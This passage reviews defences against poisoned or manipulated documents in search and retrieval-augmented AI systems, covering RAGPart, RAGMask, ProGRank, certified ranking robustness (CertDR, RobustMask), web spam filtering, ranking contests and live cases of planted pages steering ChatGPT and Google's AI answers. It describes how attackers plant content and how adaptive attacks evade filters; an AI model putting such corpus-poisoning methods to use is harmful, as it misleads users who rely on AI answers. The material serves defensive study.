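Pathmanathan and colleagues observe that the text an attacker adds to get a passage retrieved is usually a small part of the passage. Their first method, RAGPart, cuts each document into five fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every possible group of three. It retrieves a separate list of documents for each of the ten groups and keeps the documents that appear most often across the lists.

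Averaging fragment scores dilutes the effect of the added text. If one fragment of a planted document scores 0.9 for the query and the other four score 0.1, the average is 0.26. But averaging also lowers the score of a clean document that answers the query in one fragment. If that fragment scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.3, the average is 0.42.

RAGMask works on documents that the retriever has already returned. It hides one short stretch of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a threshold, RAGMask deletes it, and the system then ranks the documents again. However, hiding the sentence that answers the query also lowers the similarity.

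Pathmanathan and colleagues tried both methods on four retrievers. The table below shows the results on NQ against documents that a language model had rewritten to match the query. Each cell gives the percentage of queries that returned a planted document, then the percentage of clean queries that returned a relevant one.

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91 / 78 | 6 / 54 | 8 / 69 |
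| ANCE | 79 / 55 | 3 / 18 | 8 / 35 |
| Multilingual E5 | 81 / 94 | 7 / 76 | 4 / 80 |
| GTE Large | 70 / 69 | 5 / 49 | 7 / 59 |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, including this fluent one. However, RAGPart lowered clean success by 18 to 37 points and RAGMask by 9 to 20, which is hard to reconcile with Pathmanathan and colleagues' description of the defences as preserving the retriever's usefulness. Few search engines could accept such losses on every query to stop an occasional attack.

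RAGMask may have better settings than its usual ones. On the finance forum FiQA, clean success was 74% and attack success 95% without a defence. RAGMask's usual threshold of 0.01 with ten-token masks reduced these to 66% and 7%. A threshold of 0.05 with 25-token masks reduced them to 71% and 9%, a much smaller loss of clean success for nearly the same protection. At a threshold of 0.5, clean success did not change, presumably because RAGMask deleted almost nothing, yet attack success still fell to 57%. Something other than masking may therefore account for part of the improvement.

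RAGPart's averaging also seems to matter more than its vote. When Pathmanathan and colleagues averaged all five fragments into one vector, which left only one list and so no vote, attack success on FiQA was 7%, compared with 14% for groups of three. Clean success was 60% in both cases. A search engine could therefore store one vector per document instead of ten. Cutting documents into 20 fragments lowered clean success to 26% or less.

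*ProGRank* repeatedly hides random words in a passage, or switches off random parts of the encoder, and measures how much the gradient of the similarity score changes between runs. The idea is that an optimised passage's score depends on a few fragile features, so its gradients should be less stable. ProGRank subtracts a penalty for this instability from the score. On NQ and MS MARCO, this reduced the rate at which planted passages appeared in the top 50 to around 30%, and they fell much further in the ranking than clean passages did.

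The method multiplies the penalty by σ(s − μ), where s is the passage's cosine score, μ is a high score for that query and σ is the logistic function. This factor is meant to reduce the penalty for passages that score too low to reach the top. But it falls only from 0.55 for a passage 0.2 above μ to 0.45 for one 0.2 below. Unless the implementation rescales the scores, a low-ranked passage loses almost as much as an equally unstable one near the top.

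### Fluent promotion and attackers who know the defence

Of these defences, only perplexity filters depend directly on odd wording. ProGRank and the length limits rely on side effects of optimisation, which a fluent passage that is simply relevant may lack. TrustRAG works only if there are several similar passages, and GRADA only if the planted passage differs from its neighbours. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot stop a false document that is on topic in its own right, such as one that gives the wrong city as the capital of France.

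None of these studies tested a page with a promotional insertion, but such a page would probably get past all of these defences. Most of its text is genuine, so it resembles its neighbours and has a vector of ordinary length. RAGMask deletes text that raises the page's similarity to the query. An advertisement usually lowers that similarity, so RAGMask would keep the advertisement and might delete parts of the answer. RAGPart could even help the advertiser, because averaging limits how much one off-topic fragment can lower the page's ranking.

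There is little evidence on attackers who adapt to a defence. Ben-Tov and Sharif evaded both perplexity and length filters once they wrote passages with the filter in mind. *ProGRank* reports that its defence remained effective against attacks designed to evade it. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would require fragments with unusually long vectors, which an engine could detect, but they did not test an attack optimised against the averaged vector. When they spread the optimised words through the whole document, at most 8% of attacks succeeded against RAGPart with groups of three. Zheng and colleagues used four existing attacks, none of which is designed to make the planted passage resemble its neighbours. An attacker could do that by copying sentences from pages that already rank well.

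*TriShieldRAG* is more candid than most about this problem. Its first layer of defence failed against the mildest adaptive attacker in its tests.

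## Mathematical guarantees for the top of the ranking

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot show that it will withstand new ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proof does not cover attacks that exceed the limit.

### Certified top-K robustness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, defined such a guarantee for search. A ranker has certified top-K robustness for a query if no document outside the first K results can enter them through any permitted change:

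rank(d′) > K, for every candidate d ranked below K and every permitted version d′ of d

Nobody can check every version, so the defender needs an upper limit B on how much any permitted change can raise a document's score. The guarantee then holds if

score of document K − score of document K + 1 > B

where B is the largest limit for any document below K. It holds however many of those documents the attacker edits, since each of them would still score below the unedited document at K.

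The definition covers only candidates on the shortlist. It does not cover changes to documents already in the first K, because Wu and colleagues saw no need for anyone to attack those. It also does not cover pages written from scratch, which have no earlier score to which a limit could apply.

An ordinary neural ranker has no useful bound B, since changing a single word can change its score a lot. Randomised smoothing creates one by scoring many randomly altered copies of each document and using the average as the document's score. An attacker's edit can change the average only through the copies it affects, and the defender can calculate how common those are. The defender doesn't need to know how the ranker works, only that its scores have a fixed range, here 0 to 1.

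### CertDR and the attacker's vocabulary

CertDR, the defence that Wu and colleagues built on this idea, makes its copies by replacing words with random synonyms. Each word's perturbation set contains the word itself and its nearest neighbours in a synonym table. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' sets usually overlap, so many of the random copies could have come from either version of the document.

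For each word w, CertDR finds the synonym whose set overlaps least with its own and calls the shared fraction o_w. If the attacker may change E words, the limit on the rise in the average score is

B = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_E)

using the E words with the smallest overlaps. Suppose the set for "fever" has ten words and shares eight with the set for "temperature", and no other synonym overlaps less. Changing that word can raise the average by at most 0.2. Changing three such words can raise it by at most 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49.

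In their experiments, Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a synonym. If a passage had 30 such words, each with an overlap of 0.98, B would be 0.45. They also proved that nobody can tighten the limit without knowing more about the ranker.

The guarantee depends on the defender having the attacker's synonym table. If the attacker uses a word from outside that table, the overlap between the two perturbation sets may be 0. B is then 1, and the proof no longer rules out anything. Real attackers have no reason to keep to a published table, and can misspell words or choose them with a language model.

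Even with a known table, CertDR could certify few queries. The results table gives the percentage of 200 MS MARCO queries certified for each K. Duet is an older neural ranker.

| K | BERT, web pages | BERT, passages | Duet, passages | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A query without a certificate may still be safe, because the limit assumes the worst ranker consistent with the average scores. A certificate also requires a large score gap at exactly the right place in the list. With 100 candidates and scores between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores differ by at most about 0.01 on average. This helps explain why certification rates don't fall steadily as K grows. For BERT on passages, CertDR certified 7.5% of queries at K = 4 but 15% at K = 5.

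Random sampling makes the test even stricter. Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 altered copies to be 95% confident in each certificate, and allowed for an estimation error of 0.086. A gap smaller than this would fail the test even if synonyms had no effect on the ranker. Scoring more copies would reduce the error, but each one requires another run of the model.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

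*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use the synonym table. It replaces a random share of the words in each copy with the mask token that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. The attacker may replace up to a stated number of words with anything.

The method comes from image recognition. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed random parts of an image and took a consensus of the classifier's decisions on what was left. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the method to text classification as RanMASK.

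The limit for a ranker follows from counting copies. Suppose a document has T words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker changes R. There are C(T, k) ways to choose the visible words, where C(T, k) is the number of different sets of k items that can come from T. In C(T − R, k) of these, every changed word is hidden. Those copies look the same before and after the attack, so they get the same scores. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

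Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

Only these copies can alter the average. If β is their mean score after the attack and β₀ is the mean score of the corresponding copies before it, then

change in average score = Δ × (β − β₀)

Since β₀ cannot be negative, the average can rise by at most Δ × β, which is at most Δ because β cannot exceed 1.

Hiding about 90% of an average 58-word MS MARCO passage leaves six words visible. If the attacker changes three words, the share of copies that hide all three is

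C(55, 6) / C(58, 6) = (52 × 51 × 50) / (58 × 57 × 56) = 0.716

so Δ is about 0.28. If the attacker changes 17 words, or 29% of the passage, only 11% of copies hide them all and Δ is about 0.89. Other masking rates give:

| Words visible out of 58 | Δ, 1 changed | Δ, 3 changed | Δ, 6 changed | Δ, 17 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (30% hidden) | 0.71 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 23 (60% hidden) | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
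| 6 (90% hidden) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1 (98% hidden) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A strong guarantee therefore requires hiding nearly all the text, which makes it hard to judge relevance. In the earlier 19-word SIGMET passage, hiding 90% of the words would leave two, and "sigmet" would be visible in only about one copy in ten. Zeng and colleagues had the same problem when classifying sentiment, which often depends on one or two words. With 90% of the words hidden, their classifier was right on 49.6% of film reviews, no better than guessing.

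A guarantee stated as a percentage of the text is also much harder to achieve for full web pages than for passages. On a web page of 1,129 words with 90% hidden, changing three words gives a Δ of 0.27, almost the same as in the short passage. Changing 17 words, only 1.5% of the page, gives a Δ of 0.84.

### The error in RobustMask's printed proof

The theorem that Liu and colleagues print has an extra factor:

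printed limit = Δ × β / C(T, k)

The factor 1/C(T, k) is the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. Δ already sums this probability over every set that contains a changed word, so the printed formula appears to count it twice.

A four-word example disproves the printed theorem. If two words are visible in each copy, there are six possible copies, and any given word is visible in three of them. Suppose the attacker changes one word, and the ranker gives a copy a score of 1 if the new word is visible and 0 otherwise. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5. This exceeds the printed limit of 0.5 × 1 / 6, or about 0.08, but equals the corrected limit of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

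For the 58-word passage with six words visible, C(T, k) is 40,475,358, so the printed limit for 17 changed words is at most 0.00000002. RobustMask's certification algorithm uses the same expression, and the limit stays almost zero no matter how many words change. The algorithm would therefore certify nearly any query for which the scores at ranks 10 and 11 differ at all, even if the attacker replaced the entire eleventh document with a copy of the first.

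The algorithm also estimates β from the wrong text, so removing the factor would not fully repair the method. β should be the mean score of the attacked copies, which the defender doesn't have. The algorithm instead scores masked copies of the unattacked document. In the four-word example, those copies all score 0, so the estimated limit would be 0 even though the attack raises the average by 0.5.

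The mistake probably comes from adapting RanMASK. Zeng and colleagues wanted to bound how far support for the correct class could fall, and the β for that bound does come from the original text. A ranking attack raises a score, so the relevant β comes from the attacked text instead. Without more information about the ranker, the only safe value is β = 1, which Liu and colleagues describe as the looser choice that Levine and Feizi made.

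A subtler weakness specific to RanMASK is that Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, whereas an attacker would change the most influential words. Suppose a text has 100 words, each copy shows one of them, and 90 of the words lead to the right class. If the attacker changes 44 words, their estimate leaves 0.9 × (1 − 0.44), or 50.4%, of the votes for the right class. But if all 44 were among the 90 helpful words, the attack could leave only 46%.

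In January 2026, the public record for Liu and colleagues' preprint listed only the original version of 29 December 2025, and no corrected version appears to have followed.

### What remains of the 30% claim

Liu and colleagues report that RobustMask certifies over 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of their content. The printed proof doesn't support this claim. With the corrected limit and β = 1, certifying a typical passage at the 30% level with 90% of words hidden would require the tenth document to score at least 0.89 more than the eleventh. A query's scores can have at most one drop that large, and it would have to fall between those two ranks.

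RobustMask also trains its model to compare two documents directly, so a certificate could instead use the share of masked copies in which the higher-ranked document wins. Guaranteeing that this document keeps its majority would require Δ to be below 0.5. For the 58-word passage with six words visible, this allows at most six changed words, or about 10%, and only if the vote was almost unanimous before the attack. Zeng and colleagues' results for text classifiers are in the same range, and at their best setting they could certify at least half the texts in a news collection against changes to 11.8% of the words.

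Some very short passages might still qualify at 30%, because changing three words in a ten-word passage with one word visible gives a Δ of only 0.3. But the 20% figure has no valid proof for ordinary passages. It is also unclear how Liu and colleagues calculated it, because the printed rule would have certified nearly every query against any number of changes. Their code may have differed from the algorithm in the paper.

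The RobustMask paper also compares its certified rate of 58% of queries at K = 10 with CertDR's 9.5%. Even if both figures were sound, they would not be directly comparable. CertDR's certificate allows the attacker to change every word, but only to listed synonyms. RobustMask's allows any replacement but limits the number of changes, and the paper does not state the limit used for the 58% figure.

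### Results against actual attacks

A defence can stop real attacks even if its proof is wrong. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that RobustMask reduced the success rate of PRADA, the synonym attack, from 57.4% to 16.7%. The starting figure is misleading because it is the rate that remained with CertDR in Wu and colleagues' experiments. In the same experiments, PRADA succeeded 91.4% of the time against an undefended BERT ranker on passages. The 16.7% doesn't appear in either of RobustMask's tables of attack results.

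Wu and colleagues calculated the 57.4% only on queries that CertDR had certified. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, because they counted any rise in rank as a success, whereas the certificate covers only entry into the first K. However, the samples were small. At the K they used, the certified rates correspond to 30 of the 200 passage queries and only six web-page queries, for which they report a 40% success rate.

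RobustMask's top-ten results on the TREC 2019 queries are more informative. The headings label the figures as defence success rates, but the paper discusses them as attack success rates, which fits the pattern of the figures. The "Collision" attack adds text that is unrelated to the query but optimised so that the ranker scores it as relevant.

| Ranker | Query added | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
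| BERT, undefended | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| BERT, trained on PAT attacks | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| BERT, 30% hidden | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| BERT, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| BERT, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| BGE, undefended | 97.6% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| BGE, 60% hidden | 14.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| BGE, 90% hidden | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

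Masking reduced every attack's success, and heavier masking mostly reduced it further. The attacks changed at most 5% of the text, about three words in an average passage, so these results don't test the 30% claim. Nearly all the percentages fit samples of 41 or 42 attacks, where a single attack would change the success rate by about 2.4 percentage points. Adversarial training on PAT did slightly better against PRADA than masking at 30% or 60%, but the difference is too small to mean much.

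Some of the protection may come from disrupting the attacker's search. Attacks like PRADA try one change at a time and keep those that help, and averaging or voting can hide small improvements. Zeng and colleagues noticed this effect in their classifiers, where counting votes instead of averaging raw outputs raised accuracy under one such attack from 42.7% to 55.1%, although the underlying classifier was the same. An attacker who searched differently might succeed more often.

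### Conflicting figures for the cost on ordinary queries

Liu and colleagues put CertDR's cost on clean queries at roughly 3% to 5%, and RobustMask's at 1% to 2%. Wu and colleagues report a much larger loss for CertDR, as does *Stop Hardening Everything*, whose Liu and colleagues are a different team from the one behind RobustMask. The published MRR@10 results are:

| Study | Ranker and collection | Undefended | With CertDR | Relative loss |
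|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | BERT, web pages | 0.443 | 0.364 | 18% |
| *Stop Hardening Everything* | monoBERT, passages | 0.383 | 0.321 | 16% |
| *Stop Hardening Everything* | monoT5, passages | 0.394 | 0.332 | 16% |
| *RobustMask* | BERT trained on pairs, passages | 0.343 | 0.319 | 7% |

The conflict is partly due to units. The "3% to 5%" matches the drop in percentage points from a standard BERT ranker to CertDR in RobustMask's results, where MRR@10 fell from 0.352 to 0.319 and nDCG@10 from 0.415 to 0.369. Those losses are 9% and 11% of the original scores. Different rankers and query samples may explain the rest of the conflict. A loss of about a sixth seems more likely, since CertDR's designers found it in their own tests and had little reason to overstate it. *Stop Hardening Everything* is not independent confirmation, because it shares four authors with the CertDR paper.

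CertDR would reduce ranking quality even more if the ranker were not retrained on documents with random synonyms. In Wu and colleagues' test, skipping this step reduced MRR@10 to 0.226, about half the original score.

RobustMask's figures look much better, but they may not measure the full defence. With 60% of words hidden in training, MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 0.341, compared with 0.343 for the same model without the defence. Liu and colleagues attribute the small loss to a mismatch between training on masked text and testing on unmasked text. This suggests that they tested the retrained ranker without the random masking that the certificate requires.

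The CertDR figures in the same comparison evidently do include the effect of its random substitutions. Without retraining, its MRR@10 fell to 0.195, which could not have happened if an unchanged ranker had read unchanged passages. The comparison therefore seems to include the loss in ranking quality from smoothing for CertDR but not for RobustMask.

Liu and colleagues tested averaging over masked copies on the TREC 2019 queries and describe a minor decline in most cases. With only 43 judged queries, a moderate loss could go unnoticed. They report no clean results for a masked version of BGE, so its perfect record against attacks at 90% masking could be partly because the ranker had become insensitive to the text.

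Smoothing also multiplies the work of reranking. Liu and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 masked copies per document and found little difference in MRR. With 100 copies of each of 100 candidates, a cross-encoder has to score 10,000 texts per query instead of 100. Liu and colleagues consider the overhead low because their ranker is small and can process copies in parallel, but scoring that many texts with a large language model would take a lot of compute.

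### Inserted sentences and pages already at the top

A limit on substituted words compares two texts position by position, so it doesn't apply when an attacker adds a sentence. The 13-word MacBook sentence lengthened the SIGMET passage from 19 words to 32. Padding the end of the original passage with 13 blank positions would make the lengths equal, but the attacker would then have changed 41% of the positions, and with three of the 32 visible, Δ would be 0.80.

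Adding text at the start is worse, because it moves every word after it. In their attack tests, Liu and colleagues put the added text at the start and cut an equal length from the end, so that they could treat the insertion as word replacement. This keeps the length constant, but the remaining words still move. If "A B C D E F" becomes "X A B C D E", one added word changes all six positions. The results suggest that their masking may still reduce the success of such attacks, but a certificate for a few changed words doesn't cover these attacks.

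Research on text classifiers offers a possible way forward. *Text-CRS* (2023) provides certificates for several word-level operations, including insertion, and *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths a classifier by deleting random words. Deletion suits insertions better than masking because once all the added words are deleted, the remaining text is the same wherever they were inserted. The limit would still be weak for a whole added sentence. If a ranker deleted each word with a probability of 90%, only 25% of copies would lose all 13 added words, so the average score could still rise by as much as 0.75.

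*SMSR* (2026) applies the masking argument to whole entries instead of words. It protects an AI agent's stored memory when an attacker controls a limited number of the retrievable entries. If two of 50 entries are malicious and the system samples five at random, 19% of samples contain at least one malicious entry, regardless of its content. A similar method could protect an answer that a RAG system assembles from many pages, but not a ranking that scores each page separately, because leaving out other pages doesn't change the malicious page's score.

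None of these guarantees covers an advertisement inserted into a page that already ranks third, because certified top-K robustness concerns only pages that an edit moves into the first K results. Smoothing may even help the advertiser, since the masking argument limits falls in score as well as rises. If an advertiser replaces three words of a 58-word passage with a brand name, the average score can fall by at most 0.28. Wu and colleagues suggest a stronger guarantee for future work, in which the order of the first K results could not change at all. This would also help the advertiser, because the page would keep its rank after the promotion was inserted.

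## Evidence from web spam, ranking contests and live search services

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers wrote the attacks and chose how many attacked passages to put in the collection. On the web, outsiders write manipulative pages and adapt them to whatever the search engine ranks highly. Evidence from such conditions is older or less controlled, but it includes a test of spam penalties on a collection full of real spam.

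### A web crawl full of spam

ClueWeb09 is a snapshot of about a billion web pages from early 2009. Search results were unexpectedly poor when TREC first used it that year. In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) suspected spam and checked samples of the top-ten results from two of their own systems. In the full English collection of 500 million pages, spam made up 81% of one system's sampled results and 64% of the other's. In a subset of 50 million pages, the figures were 64% and 46%. The researchers counted worthless pages as spam along with deceptive ones, because a page author's intent is often unclear.

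They then trained a very simple classifier. Its features are the overlapping four-byte strings in the first 35,000 bytes of a page, so the word "spammy" contributes "spam", "pamm" and "ammy". The classifier notes only whether each string occurs and adds up the learned weights of those that do. The total estimates

log [P(spam) / P(not spam)]

An ordinary PC scored every English page in about 48 hours. Each page's score is the same for every query, as is the detector's estimate in a confidence discount.

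Cormack and colleagues trained three versions of a spam classifier. One used human labels from an older crawl of British websites, and another used 756 pages that one of their teams had labelled in under two and a half hours. For the third, which needed no human labelling for the task, they treated all the top results of 1,000 popular searches as spam and pages from a human-edited web directory as clean. On separately labelled pages from the full English collection, this third version scored a random spam page higher than a random clean one 88% of the time. The figure was 94% for the version trained on British sites and 95% for an average of all three. Spam detection therefore transferred between crawls much better than Chen and colleagues' classifiers transferred between laboratory attacks.

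Cormack and colleagues tested the effect on search by removing the spammiest pages from every ranked list that teams had submitted to TREC's main web task. The table shows their results averaged across these lists. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant. It is partly estimated here because assessors had not judged every page that moved up.

| Collection | No filter | Spammiest 50% removed | Spammiest 70% removed |
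|---|---|---|---|
| Full English collection (37 lists) | 0.251 | 0.406 | 0.421 |
| Smaller subset (34 lists) | 0.368 | 0.459 | 0.444 |

The percentages refer to the full English collection, so the same thresholds probably removed a smaller share of the subset. Removing pages at random made almost no difference.

On the full collection, the 70% filter improved 36 of the 37 lists. It raised the precision of the lowest-scoring system, a basic one, from 0.084 to 0.442, which was higher than that of any unfiltered list. Systems' scores before and after filtering were almost uncorrelated (0.09), so spam had affected the original scores more than the differences between ranking methods had.

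A filter this aggressive worked because spam was so common. If 64% of results were promotional, about 92% of the flags from Parry and colleagues' detector would be correct, but this would fall to 6% if only 1% of results were promotional. The heavier filter did worse than the lighter one on the subset, which had less spam. An operator therefore can't copy a setting from one collection to another, even with the same detector.

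The best thresholds in the table were chosen using the same 50 queries as the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. A second experiment avoided this problem and moved spam down the list instead of deleting it. For each position in a query's list, Cormack and colleagues chose the spam threshold that worked best on the other 49 queries, then filled the position with the highest-ranked unused page that passed it. Average precision over the first 30 results rose from 0.257 to 0.395. For a list that already used Yahoo's spam labels, precision at 10 rose from 0.404 to 0.472.

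The 70% filter made only one list worse, lowering its precision from 0.352 to 0.340. That list contained only Wikipedia pages and was the closest thing in the study to a clean collection. One list is too little to estimate how much the filter would hurt results for ordinary queries, but one would expect a drop when there is no spam to remove.

These results are less encouraging for promotional insertions. Most of the spam pages had nothing useful on them, so users lost little when the filter removed them. A classifier that scores whole pages might well miss a single advertisement on an otherwise useful page. The crawl was also frozen, so spammers could not respond to the filter.

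### Contests between human authors

Authors' responses to rankings are hard to study on the live web because people edit pages for many reasons. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran a contest among 52 students instead. For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote competing pages of up to 150 words and revised them over eight rounds, earning course credit for ranking highly. After each round they saw the ranking and their rivals' pages, but knew nothing about how the ranker worked. The ranker was LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees that use features such as how often query words occur. Raifer and colleagues also penalised pages that human annotators had marked as stuffed with keywords.

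Losing students copied the winners. Pages that lost at least four rounds before winning gradually became more like the previous winners, for example in their share of query words and of common words such as "the". These values moved towards the winners' whether they had started higher or lower. Few students kept first place for more than three or four rounds in a row.

Raifer and colleagues explain this behaviour with a game in which authors know only that the score peaks somewhere, perhaps at a certain number of query words. The last winner is the best evidence of where the peak is, so moving towards it limits how much an author can regret the choice. They also trained a classifier to predict which losing page would win next, using only the changes authors had made. It was right for 87.8% of pages, while predicting that every page would lose was right for 75.3%. Authors can therefore learn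 a good deal from the results alone, so keeping the ranking function secret gives limited protection.

### What made rankings more stable

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) compared rankers on the students' pages. They reranked the pages from each round with LambdaMART and with RankSVM, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They then measured how much the order changed between consecutive rounds.

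| Measure | LambdaMART | RankSVM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of page pairs that swapped places | 0.343 | 0.264 |
| Share of rounds with a new top page | 0.599 | 0.401 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

RankSVM's rankings were significantly more stable than LambdaMART's, and the small difference in accuracy, measured by nDCG@5, was not significant. Within each method, rankings were also more stable with stronger regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple. Regularisation keeps the weights small in RankSVM and means fewer and smaller trees in LambdaMART.

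Goren and colleagues derive the result for linear rankers from a bound on how far an edit can change a score:

|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖v‖

Here d is the page's list of feature values, v is the change that the edit makes to them, and w is the list of weights. Smaller weights give a smaller bound, but not necessarily more stable rankings. Halving every weight would halve both the effect of an edit and the score gaps between pages, leaving every ranking unchanged. Regularisation can help only by changing the relative weights of features, so the evidence that it helps comes from the contest data, not the formula.

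The comparison probably also favours RankSVM, because the students had tailored their pages to a LambdaMART ranker, not to RankSVM. Stability is not always desirable, because a ranking should change when a page really improves. Too much regularisation can also make a ranker worse. On ClueWeb09, RankSVM's ranking quality tended to fall when the weights became very small.

Goren and colleagues conjecture that any ranker will be more stable if its training makes it less sensitive to the particular training examples. They tested only these two methods, neither of which is a neural ranker that takes text directly as input.

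### Contests with neural rankers

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024) ran the first contests with a neural ranker, based on BERT. Each student tried to rank well for several queries that expressed the same need. Doing so was much harder with the neural ranker than with a feature-based one, because the neural ranker's results differed more from query to query. This variation makes it harder for one manipulated page to dominate a topic, but it could also give users inconsistent results when they rephrase a question.

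Their theoretical analysis suggests that such contests may never settle. With two authors and three queries, a stable outcome exists only if a page can earn the highest possible score for a query by devoting half its text or less to that query. Even if exactly half is needed, authors who always make their best reply to each other can repeat the same cycle of edits.

Copying also allows one bad page to influence others. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which the organisers planted pages in the top positions. Some of these pages were irrelevant to the query, and students who imitated them made their own pages irrelevant too. A successful ranking attack could therefore also reduce the quality of pages that the attacker does not control.

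To discourage copying, Mordo and colleagues ran new contests with the dense retriever E5 and a ranking rule that penalises repetition:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × (highest similarity to a page already ranked above)

Students copied winners less under this rule than when pages were ranked by relevance alone, and their pages were more varied. The rule conflicts with the reasoning behind GRADA, the defence that promotes passages that resemble their neighbours. If honest authors copy a manipulated winner, GRADA will count the resemblance as evidence that the winning page is trustworthy.

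Penalising similarity can also make rankings unstable. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed two common ways to diversify results and found that document authors may never reach a point where they have no reason to keep editing. The researchers propose ranking functions that guarantee such a point, but their analysis assumes that document authors know exactly how the ranker works.

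### Language models as authors

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Four or five copies of the same model, each playing a different character, competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 commercial queries. Their pages became more alike than the students' had. When Gemma wrote the pages, only about half of those in a ranked list were still distinct by the end.

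Authors behaved much the same whether the ranker was E5, Contriever or BM25, while changing the language model or its prompt had a much larger effect. Telling the models not to copy one another left more distinct pages, but human annotators gave those pages lower grades for quality and relevance in most rounds. Using copies of one model probably exaggerated the similarity, since the real web has a wider mix of authors.

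*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on the outcomes of ranking contests, and these models consistently beat ones that relied on prompts. They also did well under rankers they had not trained against, so an operator can't assume that replacing the ranker will make them ineffective.

These contests mostly concern legitimate edits, and none of the authors had a product to advertise. The contests are good evidence of how people and models try to rank higher, but they don't measure how well a detector works against authors who want to keep an advertisement on the page.

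Penalties can also discourage useful edits. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulates a platform whose AI answers cite web pages, and finds that conventional defences can lead authors to change little. It proposes penalising suspected manipulation while also rewarding authors for adding facts that their sources support. In the simulations, authors then made more substantial improvements and the AI answers got better. Nobody appears to have tried this on a live service.

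### Planted pages in live AI answers

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that one web page can be enough to change an AI answer (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, 2026). He published a page on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo notes that it may only have been slower to pick up the page. The OECD added the case to its database of AI incidents.

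Futurism points out that there was hardly any other information on the subject, so Germain's page didn't have to outrank good answers. A retriever that returned it was arguably working correctly, since no page matched the question better. The systems failed by trusting a single unsupported source. Promoting a page is much harder when it has competition, as Ben-Tov and Sharif found with plain advertisements for their invented phone brand.

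Commercial cases are more relevant to ordinary users. By May 2025, search practitioners had noticed AI Overviews citing lists in which companies ranked themselves the best in their field, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. These pages are hard to police because people comparing products may want such lists, and a company's own list can contain accurate information. A later BBC investigation found people using the technique on topics such as medical supplements and retirement planning, according to a summary on the website Random Chaos, a weaker source than the BBC itself.

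Attackers can also exploit pages with user comments, because anyone can add text to a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions lead to user-written content. This figure measures how exposed the systems are, and most of that content may be honest.

### Google's policies and what remains unpublished

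In May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. Gizmodo reported that Google says it finds violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results.

Google uses both demotion and removal, though it doesn't publish its formulas. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), which covers pages that interfere with the browser's back button, distinguishes manual actions from automated demotions. It gave site owners two months to fix their pages before enforcement began. Advance notice reduces the harm to owners who broke a rule unknowingly, but it would be risky for a detector of hidden promotion if the notice told advertisers what to avoid.

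A penalty in the ordinary search results may not keep a site out of AI answers. In January 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's AI Overviews could still show sites under manual penalties. Operators have to check that the system selecting sources for AI answers applies the same penalties as the ranked list.

Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview later stopped naming Germain and said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. The change doesn't show which defence, if any, worked. Google might have blocked the page by hand or improved its detection, or the many news stories about the hoax might have given its system better sources.

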